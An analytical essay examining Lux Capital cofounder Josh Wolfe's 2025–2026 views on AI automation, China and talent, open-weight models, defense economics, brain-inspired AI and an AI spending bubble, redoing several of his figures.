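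Lux is betting against part of this with its investment in Physical Intelligence, a startup that is collecting a huge set of robot data to train a general-purpose AI for robots. In the 2025 letter, Wolfe writes that "laundry will never be the same again". If he's right about the company, manual workers will be protected from automation for some years, but not permanently.

Wolfe predicts both disruption and plenty of work for programmers. He says companies might cut their coding staff by 10 to 30 percent while the remaining programmers become 20 to 100 times as productive. He appeals to the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of something in total when it becomes more efficient to use, as happened with coal and steam engines. But if 70 percent of the programmers remain and each is 20 times as productive, they will produce 14 times as much software as before. If 90 percent remain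 and each is 100 times as productive, they will produce 90 times as much. Unless people want that much more software, the cuts will be far deeper than he predicts.

In 2025 Wolfe did see a limit to automation. He writes that an AI agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 50 steps in a row only 60.5 percent of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the agent never corrects a mistake. If it catches and fixes half of them, the figure rises to 78 percent. Wolfe recognizes that checking is crucial, and says AI will improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, for example by testing whether code runs.

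Near the end of the letter he calls superhuman intelligence "imminent" and asks what will become of nurses, critics and venture capitalists. He doesn't ask whether people will be able to control it. In 2023 he could dismiss that question partly because the machines were limited, but by 2025 he was telling investors that those limits would soon disappear.

### China, talent and the science cuts

Wolfe gave his fullest statement on China in a June 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk. He argued that "the power isn't in who has the chips, but who's using them", and that the same is true of applications. He therefore wants the world, and poorer countries especially, to use American models, whether open or closed. He said Chinese models may get ever closer to the truth on most subjects but will never discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs.

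He is surely right that widespread use brings influence, though a country still needs chips to serve hundreds of millions of users. The censorship argument is weaker for open models than for closed ones, because anyone with the weights can retrain them. The American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model in early 2025 to remove its censorship. Most users won't retrain a model, so the defaults still matter. But a government could just as easily retrain an American model to avoid subjects it forbids.

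Wolfe said he would not personally invest in Chinese companies that are part of "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of making civilian technology available to the military. Schneider had brought up Manus, a Chinese-founded AI startup with American venture funding. Wolfe declined to condemn the investors and said some such teams might be trying to leave China.

He was much harsher about Washington. He called the cuts to research funding and the barriers to foreign students the "greatest self-inflicted wound" in several generations. America won the Second World War and the Cold War partly by taking in other countries' scientists, he argued, so it should be "stapling visas" to anyone talented who wants to come. It should admit their parents as well, because an authoritarian government can use relatives at home as leverage. (His version for The Knowledge Project was narrower: an automatic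 visa for anyone educated in America who agrees to work for US companies for five years.)

Two of his figures come up in both interviews. China produces 50 percent of the world's AI graduates, he says, and supplies 38 percent of the people working on AI in the United States. They closely match the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo studied authors whose papers a leading AI conference, NeurIPS, accepted in 2022, and sorted them by where they took their first degree:

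| Group | First degree in China | First degree in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI researchers worldwide | 47% | 18% |
| Top AI researchers at US institutions | 38% | 37% |

The numbers are about right, but they describe elite researchers, not graduates or the workforce in general. Wolfe also told Schneider that the Chinese were outpacing native-born Americans "by 35-37%". In MacroPolo's data, 37 percent is the American share, and China leads by one percentage point.

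Wolfe also said international students had fallen from about 25 percent of the American student body to between 12 and 15 percent. Those figures are wrong for the country as a whole. The national share was about 6 percent in 2023–24, when the number of international students was at a record high.

Wolfe's main point still holds after these corrections, because more than a third of America's top AI researchers began their studies in China. The serious objection is espionage. Wolfe accepts that bad actors enter through the universities, perhaps with foreign funding, but calls this "a separate issue". An official deciding on a visa, however, has to consider espionage and talent together. Still, turning everyone away would keep out far more researchers than spies, and many of those researchers would go to work for China.

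### The $100 million helpline

Lux responded to the cuts with the Lux Science Helpline, committing $100 million of its $1.2 billion fund to researchers who had lost their grants. Wolfe told Schneider that the money is "specifically not grants". Lux can license a scientist's patents to one of its companies, have a company sponsor the research, or build a new company around the work. One caller was developing materials that resist radiation in space, and Lux had 17 space companies that might pay for more of that research.

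Wolfe said Lux normally waits until an idea is about 90 percent proven. Here it would accept even odds that the science fails. That is a real change, but the money may not be additional. Wolfe said on Lux's podcast in late 2024 that the firm usually puts 10 to 15 percent of a fund into companies it starts from scratch, and $100 million is about 8 percent of this fund.

It is also less than the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, spends in a day. Wolfe himself called it "a drop in the bucket" and said other venture firms would have to join in. Even then, they would fund only work that might lead to a product. He agrees that venture capital can't pay for basic science, because "there's no market for that."

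### Can America give its models away and stay ahead?

Wolfe wants America to beat China and also wants American companies to publish models that anyone in China can download. Zuckerberg wants both too. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he asked Washington to lower the barriers to open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones.

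The case for releasing American open models is good as long as China leads in open models. Developers in Nairobi or Jakarta who want a model they can run and modify themselves will use the best free one, whatever Americans withhold. If that model is Chinese, its defaults will be Chinese too, and people will build tools that suit Chinese models. An American model weaker than DeepSeek's gives Beijing little it doesn't already have.

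Keeping models closed doesn't fully protect them, because a developer can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this, and the Trump administration has promised to crack down on it. ABC News reported that Zuckerberg defends the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Wolfe's principle that power belongs to whoever uses a model also supports the case against open release, because a Chinese army that uses an American model would gain that power too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta answered that the researchers had broken its rules and that one outdated model hardly mattered. The old Llama may not have mattered much, but nobody can enforce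 rules on a downloaded file or take it back, whereas a company with a closed model can at least cut off a customer.

American companies will win few users abroad with free models unless those models are good enough to replace Chinese ones, but models that good would also be useful to China's army. Publishing models somewhat behind the best closed ones is a reasonable compromise, and roughly what Wolfe's position requires, but it works only while the gap is wide. If models became interchangeable, as he predicts, there would be no technical lead to protect. Lux does fairly well in either case, since Hugging Face hosts both Chinese and American models.

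### Riskgaming

Lux also runs Riskgaming, a program of role-playing games about political and technological crises. Danny Crichton hosts a podcast of the same name. One game, *Powering Up*, from December 2024, is about China's electric-car industry, and Business Insider played another about fake drugs in September 2025. Each player takes the part of someone in the crisis and pursues that person's interests. The games are meant to help players notice how sensible decisions by each person can add up to a bad result for everyone, which is easy to miss when reading a report.

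Wolfe says Lux has learned from the games too, and on the podcast he credited Riskgaming with much of the firm's view that capital would become scarcer. That view led Lux to look for companies that maintain old equipment. This is weak evidence that the games teach anything, because interest rates had been rising since 2022 and any investor could see that. A proper test would compare the players' later decisions with those of people who had only read a briefing on the same crisis.

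A game can expose something planners have missed, but they have to accept the result. In 2002 the US military held a large war game called Millennium Challenge, in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy side. He used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American warships almost at once. The organizers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

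## 2026: the cost of war and the search for cheaper AI

The boats and missiles in Van Riper's war game would have cost far less than the warships they sank. That kind of cost imbalance became Wolfe's main theme in 2026. He developed it in two Lux Capital letters to investors, the *Lux Q4 2025 Report* of February 21 and the first-quarter report of May 21. Lux also published letters in August and November 2025, but searches turned up none from those months in 2026.

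In the February letter, Wolfe writes that good actors have a "moral imperative" to build better technology than bad actors, to deter them and prevent war. This goes further than his defense of the Anduril investment years earlier, when he argued that funding weapons could be a decent thing to do.

### Why defense costs more than attack

Lux Capital's May letter is about what Wolfe calls the "asymmetric ledger of entropy". Entropy is a measure of disorder. An F-35 fighter has 300,000 parts, and very few of the enormous number of ways to arrange them produce a jet that flies. Almost any violent change therefore turns a jet into scrap, and never the reverse. Building is slow and takes cooperation, while one person can destroy something quickly and cheaply.

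Wolfe applies this to the missile wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. To stop six Russian missiles worth $15 million, he writes, Ukraine must fire up to 18 Patriot interceptors at $4 million each. The table uses his prices, and its last two rows combine figures that he gives separately:

| Attack and defense | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
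| Six Russian missiles, 18 Patriots | $15 million | $72 million | $4.80 |
| One wave of Iranian missiles and drones, various interceptors | $100 million | $3 billion | $30 |
| One Iranian Shahed drone, one Patriot | $40,000 | $4 million | $100 |
| One Shahed drone, one shot from Israel's Iron Beam laser | $40,000 | $2 to $5 | about 0.01 cents |

Patriots are expensive because something falling at several times the speed of sound is much harder to hit than an apartment block. The laser partly solves that engineering problem. Entropy explains why a city is easier to wreck than to build, but it doesn't explain these prices. A missile is also an intricate machine, so by Wolfe's logic destroying it should be cheap too.

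His multiplication is right, and the $4 million per Patriot matches what the US Army pays. His price for the Russian missiles is less certain. Elsewhere in the letter, Wolfe says Russia will build about 2,500 missiles this year for the price of one Artemis moon launch, which he puts at $4 billion. That is $1.6 million per missile instead of $2.5 million, and would raise the ratio from 4.8 to 7.5. But 18 Patriots is the upper limit, at three per Russian missile. With two, a common practice, the original ratio falls from 4.8 to 3.2.

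The ratio matters less than it seems, because the economies supporting Ukraine are together about 20 times the size of Russia's. It also excludes the damage the missile would have done. The three Patriots used to stop each missile cost $12 million in total. US agencies value a life at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so by that measure saving one person justifies firing all three.

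The main shortage is of Patriot interceptors. By Wolfe's numbers, Lockheed Martin makes about 600 a year, enough to stop 200 missiles, and Russia builds 200 missiles a month. He slightly overstates the problem, since his monthly figure resembles a 2025 Ukrainian intelligence estimate that included slower cruise missiles, which cheaper weapons can stop. Ballistic missiles, the main reason to use a Patriot, made up well under half of that estimate. Even counting only ballistic missiles, a year of Lockheed's output would cover just a few months of Russia's. In January 2026 Lockheed agreed with the Pentagon to raise production to 2,000 a year over seven years.

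Lasers won't close that gap soon. The $2 to $5 figure covers electricity but not the laser or its crew. Iron Beam reaches about 10 kilometers, works poorly through cloud, and has to hold its beam on one target for several seconds. It is designed for drones, rockets and mortar shells, so it could greatly change the figures in the bottom half of the table but not those in the top row.

Wolfe also gets a fact about shipbuilding wrong, although China's lead in the industry is enormous. He writes that "a single Chinese shipyard" launched more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the American industry has built since the Second World War. The comparison comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and refers to China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a large state-owned company with many shipyards.

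### Do better weapons prevent war?

Russia's behavior gives Wolfe some support. It has bombarded Ukraine for years but has not invaded Poland or the Baltic states, although Poland is the main route for Western arms. The most likely reason is that the consequences of attacking a NATO member would be too severe for Russia.

Iran is a harder case for Wolfe's argument that superior weapons prevent war. America and Israel had far better weapons than Iran, but war came anyway, and their superiority made it easier for them to attack. In February, before the American campaign began, Wolfe wrote that ending Iran's regime might bring the greatest "peace dividend" since the Second World War. He may be right about the regime, but the war still doesn't support his argument about weapons.

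The war also used up weapons meant to deter other enemies. Wolfe writes that in 16 days the US used about 40 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. This supports his case for cheap, mass-produced weapons but weakens his case for superior ones.

The older objection is that arming starts a race. If one country builds missiles to protect itself, its neighbor can't be sure of the purpose and builds more too, until both are poorer and no safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this danger is smallest when defense is cheaper than attack and others can tell the two apart. Iron Beam does well by that standard because it can't be used to destroy a city, but much of what Wolfe praises does badly, including Anduril's Barracuda-500 cruise missile and an American copy of the Shahed that costs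 $40,000.

The copy is also a problem for the idea that good actors can stay ahead. Iran designed the drone, Russia built it in large numbers, and then the US reverse-engineered it. Cheap weapons spread between rivals, and non-democracies can also pursue "affordable mass", the Pentagon's name for fielding such weapons in large numbers.

No country can safely disarm alone, so the objection works best as an argument for negotiating. Lifland (2026) makes that argument about AI in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, saying that the US should pause AI research to show China that it is serious and try very hard for a joint slowdown. If China insists on racing, Lifland would have the US resume, as slowly as it can without losing. Wolfe could accept a similar approach to weapons without giving up deterrence, since arms-control talks usually go better from a position of strength.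 But his 2026 letters focus on winning the race. A profile in The Information had already described him as looking to "accelerate the defense-tech race".

Wolfe's interest in AI heightens the worry about autonomous weapons. He praises Anduril for "software-defined kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He also wants fighter-cockpit AI that can "decide in milliseconds without phoning home". Anduril's 2019 drone needed a person to approve each attack, which no one could do in milliseconds.

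This makes military sense because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified a British jet and an American one as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews could have intervened, but they had seconds to decide and had learned to trust the software. A similar mistake between two hostile armies could start the war that the weapons were meant to deter.

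### Twenty watts and 600 megawatts

The May letter also compares the efficiency of AI with that of the human brain. Wolfe writes that a brain runs on 20 watts, while training a leading AI model in 2026 takes 600 megawatts, or 30 million times as much. He adds that a toddler needs 100,000 words to begin speaking, while a large model needs 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). He concludes that designs that move toward the brain's efficiency will prevail.

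But a watt measures how fast something uses energy, so a fair comparison has to include time. Wolfe says training lasts 16 weeks and raising a capable human takes 16 years. At 600 megawatts, 16 weeks of training uses about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, while a brain uses about 2,800 kilowatt-hours in 16 years. Training still uses about 575,000 times as much energy.

The gap shrinks much further when the training energy is divided among the model's users. A teenager's education produces one educated person, but one trained model can serve 100 million people at once, so each user's share of the training energy is 16 kilowatt-hours, about what a brain uses in five weeks. Running the model also takes energy, but Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, less time than most people need to write a paragraph. Long jobs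 by AI agents use far more.

The figure for toddlers is also wrong. Recordings made in American homes show that adults speak roughly 12,000 words a day around a small child, so an infant hears 100,000 words in little more than a week and over 4 million by its first birthday. Models still need millions of times more language than that, so Wolfe's point holds, though the multiple is far below his 150 million. He also weakens his own case by giving the brain 15 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, when the usual estimates are around 100 trillion or more.

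A chatbot can search the web for last night's scores, so Wolfe is wrong when he writes that giving models those scores "requires retraining them from scratch". He is more accurate about learning in general. A model that looks up a score today has to look it up again tomorrow, and it doesn't get better at a job over months as a new employee does.

Wolfe calls what models do with vast amounts of text "meaningfully less impressive" than a toddler's first speech. That judgment soon became outdated, since AI solved major open problems in mathematics later in 2026.

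Wolfe makes a better argument with the fruit fly, which navigates and dodges predators with about 100,000 neurons (a recent map of the fly's brain found nearly 140,000). "We can't yet build a fly", he writes. That weakness matters much more for a drone or a surgical robot, which has to make sense of its surroundings and react in time, than for an AI legal assistant.

### The bet on Flourish

Lux's main bet on brain-like AI is Flourish, the startup that began inside the firm. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Flourish had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Lux also co-led an early round for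 Reardon's earlier company, CTRL-labs, whose wristband turns nerve signals into computer commands. Meta later bought CTRL-labs for $500 million to $1 billion.

Flourish's comparison is more modest than Wolfe's. The company says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain, and it hopes to cut the card's energy use by more than a factor of ten. Pulse 2.0's *Flourish* says the full research effort could take five to ten years, though the company reports that it has already built models that learn continuously.

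Those years are the main risk in the bet, because ordinary AI is getting cheaper in the meantime. "You can't quantize a 600-megawatt model into a 20-watt brain", Wolfe writes (to quantize a model is to store its numbers less precisely so that it takes up less memory). But 600 megawatts is the power needed to train the model, and running it takes far less. Meta's largest open model already runs on two linked desktop computers. Edge AI is useful even without a 20-watt brain, because a drone has to keep flying when the enemy jams its signal, and a patient may not want medical records to leave the phone.

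Continuous learning would also make AI harder to control, though Wolfe presents it purely as an advantage. The tests developers run before release are informative because the model stays the same afterward. A model that keeps learning in the field could develop behaviors that nobody tested for, and thousands of drones could each develop different ones.

Wolfe does not ask in either of his 2026 letters whether people can keep control of advanced AI, but the companies building it were asking by the autumn. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development of their models on September 12. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry and argued that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's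 point about incentives but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, as Wolfe had wanted it to in 2023. Searches found no statement by Wolfe on the proposals.

### Two bubbles

Wolfe also worried that the labs and their suppliers were spending too much. In the February letter he writes that the biggest technology companies planned to spend over $600 billion in the year ahead, while AI revenues were in the tens of billions. The companies had begun to borrow to fund this spending, partly through arrangements that keep the debt off their books. He says that only the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 took a larger share of the American economy, at 3 percent compared with 2.1 percent for this spending. That overlooks the railroads, which by the usual estimates took more than 2.1 percent in their peak years. Railroads are also a more useful comparison, because the country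 kept the tracks even though many investors lost everything.

Lux then sent a warning letter to the founders of its portfolio companies, and published it on March 3, 2026, the day The Information covered it. According to The Information, Lux wrote that "signals suggest something is off". Yields on ten-year government bonds had fallen while stocks were near record highs, which can mean that bond investors expect a recession. *Lux Capital Warns Portfolio Founders of Macro Fragility* (Walker, 2026) lists the advice, which included planning for a 50 percent shortfall in revenue and getting promises of computing capacity in writing. The advice about computing is consistent with Wolfe's expectation of too many data centers, because a startup can run short this year even if there is a glut in three years.

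An unsigned summary on the website Infinity Compliance quotes Wolfe on "the bubble of AI, which people are afraid to talk about publicly". According to the summary, he thought fewer than ten AI startups matter and suggested that companies go public while enthusiasm is high. If he is right about the bubble, doing so would benefit founders at the expense of whoever buys the shares. Many of those buyers would be index funds, which hold people's retirement savings and, as Wolfe complains, buy without judging the price. On March 12 he discussed data centers on The Information's daily show. According to the show's description, he considers the spending on them "fundamentally irrational".

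Revenue has grown fast since then. OpenAI's revenue was already running at $25 billion a year in February, nearly four times the rate of a year earlier, and by September Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row. This is evidence that customers will pay for AI, but it doesn't show that $600 billion a year is the right amount to spend, and Anthropic could easily be one of Wolfe's ten.

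Wolfe is blunter about defense, where he expects that "bubbles will form, and most will fail". He wrote this in the same month that The Information reported Anduril was in talks to double its valuation. American venture investment in the sector had reached $21.4 billion in 2025, nearly double the previous record.

### Whose interests the arguments serve

Lux has several billion dollars in aerospace and defense, so the moral imperative to build weapons also serves its business interests. The brain comparison supports the case for Flourish. Reardon is both a founder of Flourish and a venture partner at Lux, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). Wolfe tells his investors that Flourish started inside Lux, but he doesn't mention Reardon's job there.

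Lux can benefit from Wolfe's bubble warnings, so they are weak evidence of his independence, even though talk of a bubble can lower the value of Lux's own companies. Lux had just closed a $1.5 billion fund, and Wolfe writes that its biggest position is "dry powder", money it has raised and not yet spent, so it gains if prices fall. The warning about data centers also favors edge AI, and the one about defense may deter competitors while leaving Anduril among the few expected winners.

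Wolfe's financial interest in his views does not make them wrong. Investors naturally buy what they believe in, and he argued for Anduril inside Lux when the idea was unpopular. The interest shows more in the numbers he picks. The 18 Patriots, the single shipyard, the toddler's 100,000 words and the 600 megawatts all make his case look stronger than it is, and only the synapse count makes it look weaker. His conclusions often hold after the numbers are corrected, as with the shortage of interceptors, but it is worth redoing his arithmetic before relying on it.

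### Predictions for 2027

*Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe's limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions* (Garfinkle, 2026) summarizes two forecasts Wolfe made on a Fortune podcast in June 2026. The first was that the investor Warren Buffett would die by early 2027, and that headlines would say value investing, the practice of buying shares that seem underpriced, had outlived him. Wolfe imagined the technology-heavy Nasdaq index falling 10 to 15 percent and money then moving from index funds to stock pickers.

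He called this a "lower probability, high magnitude outcome", but parts of it are quite likely. Buffett was 95, an age at which about one American man in four dies within a year, and the Nasdaq has fallen 10 percent at some point in most recent years. Only the lasting shift to value investing would be surprising. Wolfe said the prediction was not self-serving for a venture capitalist, but he had just named his wife, Lauren Taylor Wolfe, among the investors who might benefit.

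The second forecast grew out of the Iran war. In February Wolfe had listed the possible closing of the Strait of Hormuz as a known risk, and by May shipping through the strait had been restricted for 60 days. He wrote then that 30 percent of the world's fertilizer trade passes through it, that Bangladesh had shut fertilizer plants, and that a farmer who misses the planting season can't make up for it later. On the podcast he gave 10 percent odds that a food crisis on Europe's edge, perhaps in Macedonia or Bulgaria, would combine with migration to cause an economic crisis in the EU, then panic, then the rise of far-right strongmen.

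Ten percent is high for a chain that long, since each of its four links would need about a 56 percent chance of following from the one before. Bulgaria is also a strange place to expect hunger, since it exports much of its wheat. Egypt, which Wolfe mentions in the May letter as the largest importer of wheat, is more likely to go hungry. Wolfe said intelligence professionals had failed to talk him out of the idea and had told him that Europe's next Hitler or Mussolini was already alive and waiting, a claim no evidence could refute.

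Still, thinking through a disaster with a 10 percent chance of happening is useful, and Wolfe's motto for the habit is "failure comes from a failure to imagine failure". He has applied it to stock markets, harvests and his founders' revenue, but has been less willing to apply it to AI. When Crichton described an engineered epidemic in 2023, Wolfe also called it improbable and enormous in its consequences, and answered that someone would find a vaccine. He told the Fortune podcast that he is cynical about people, whose motives never change, but he also predicted, without giving odds, that "life will always continue to get better because of technology".
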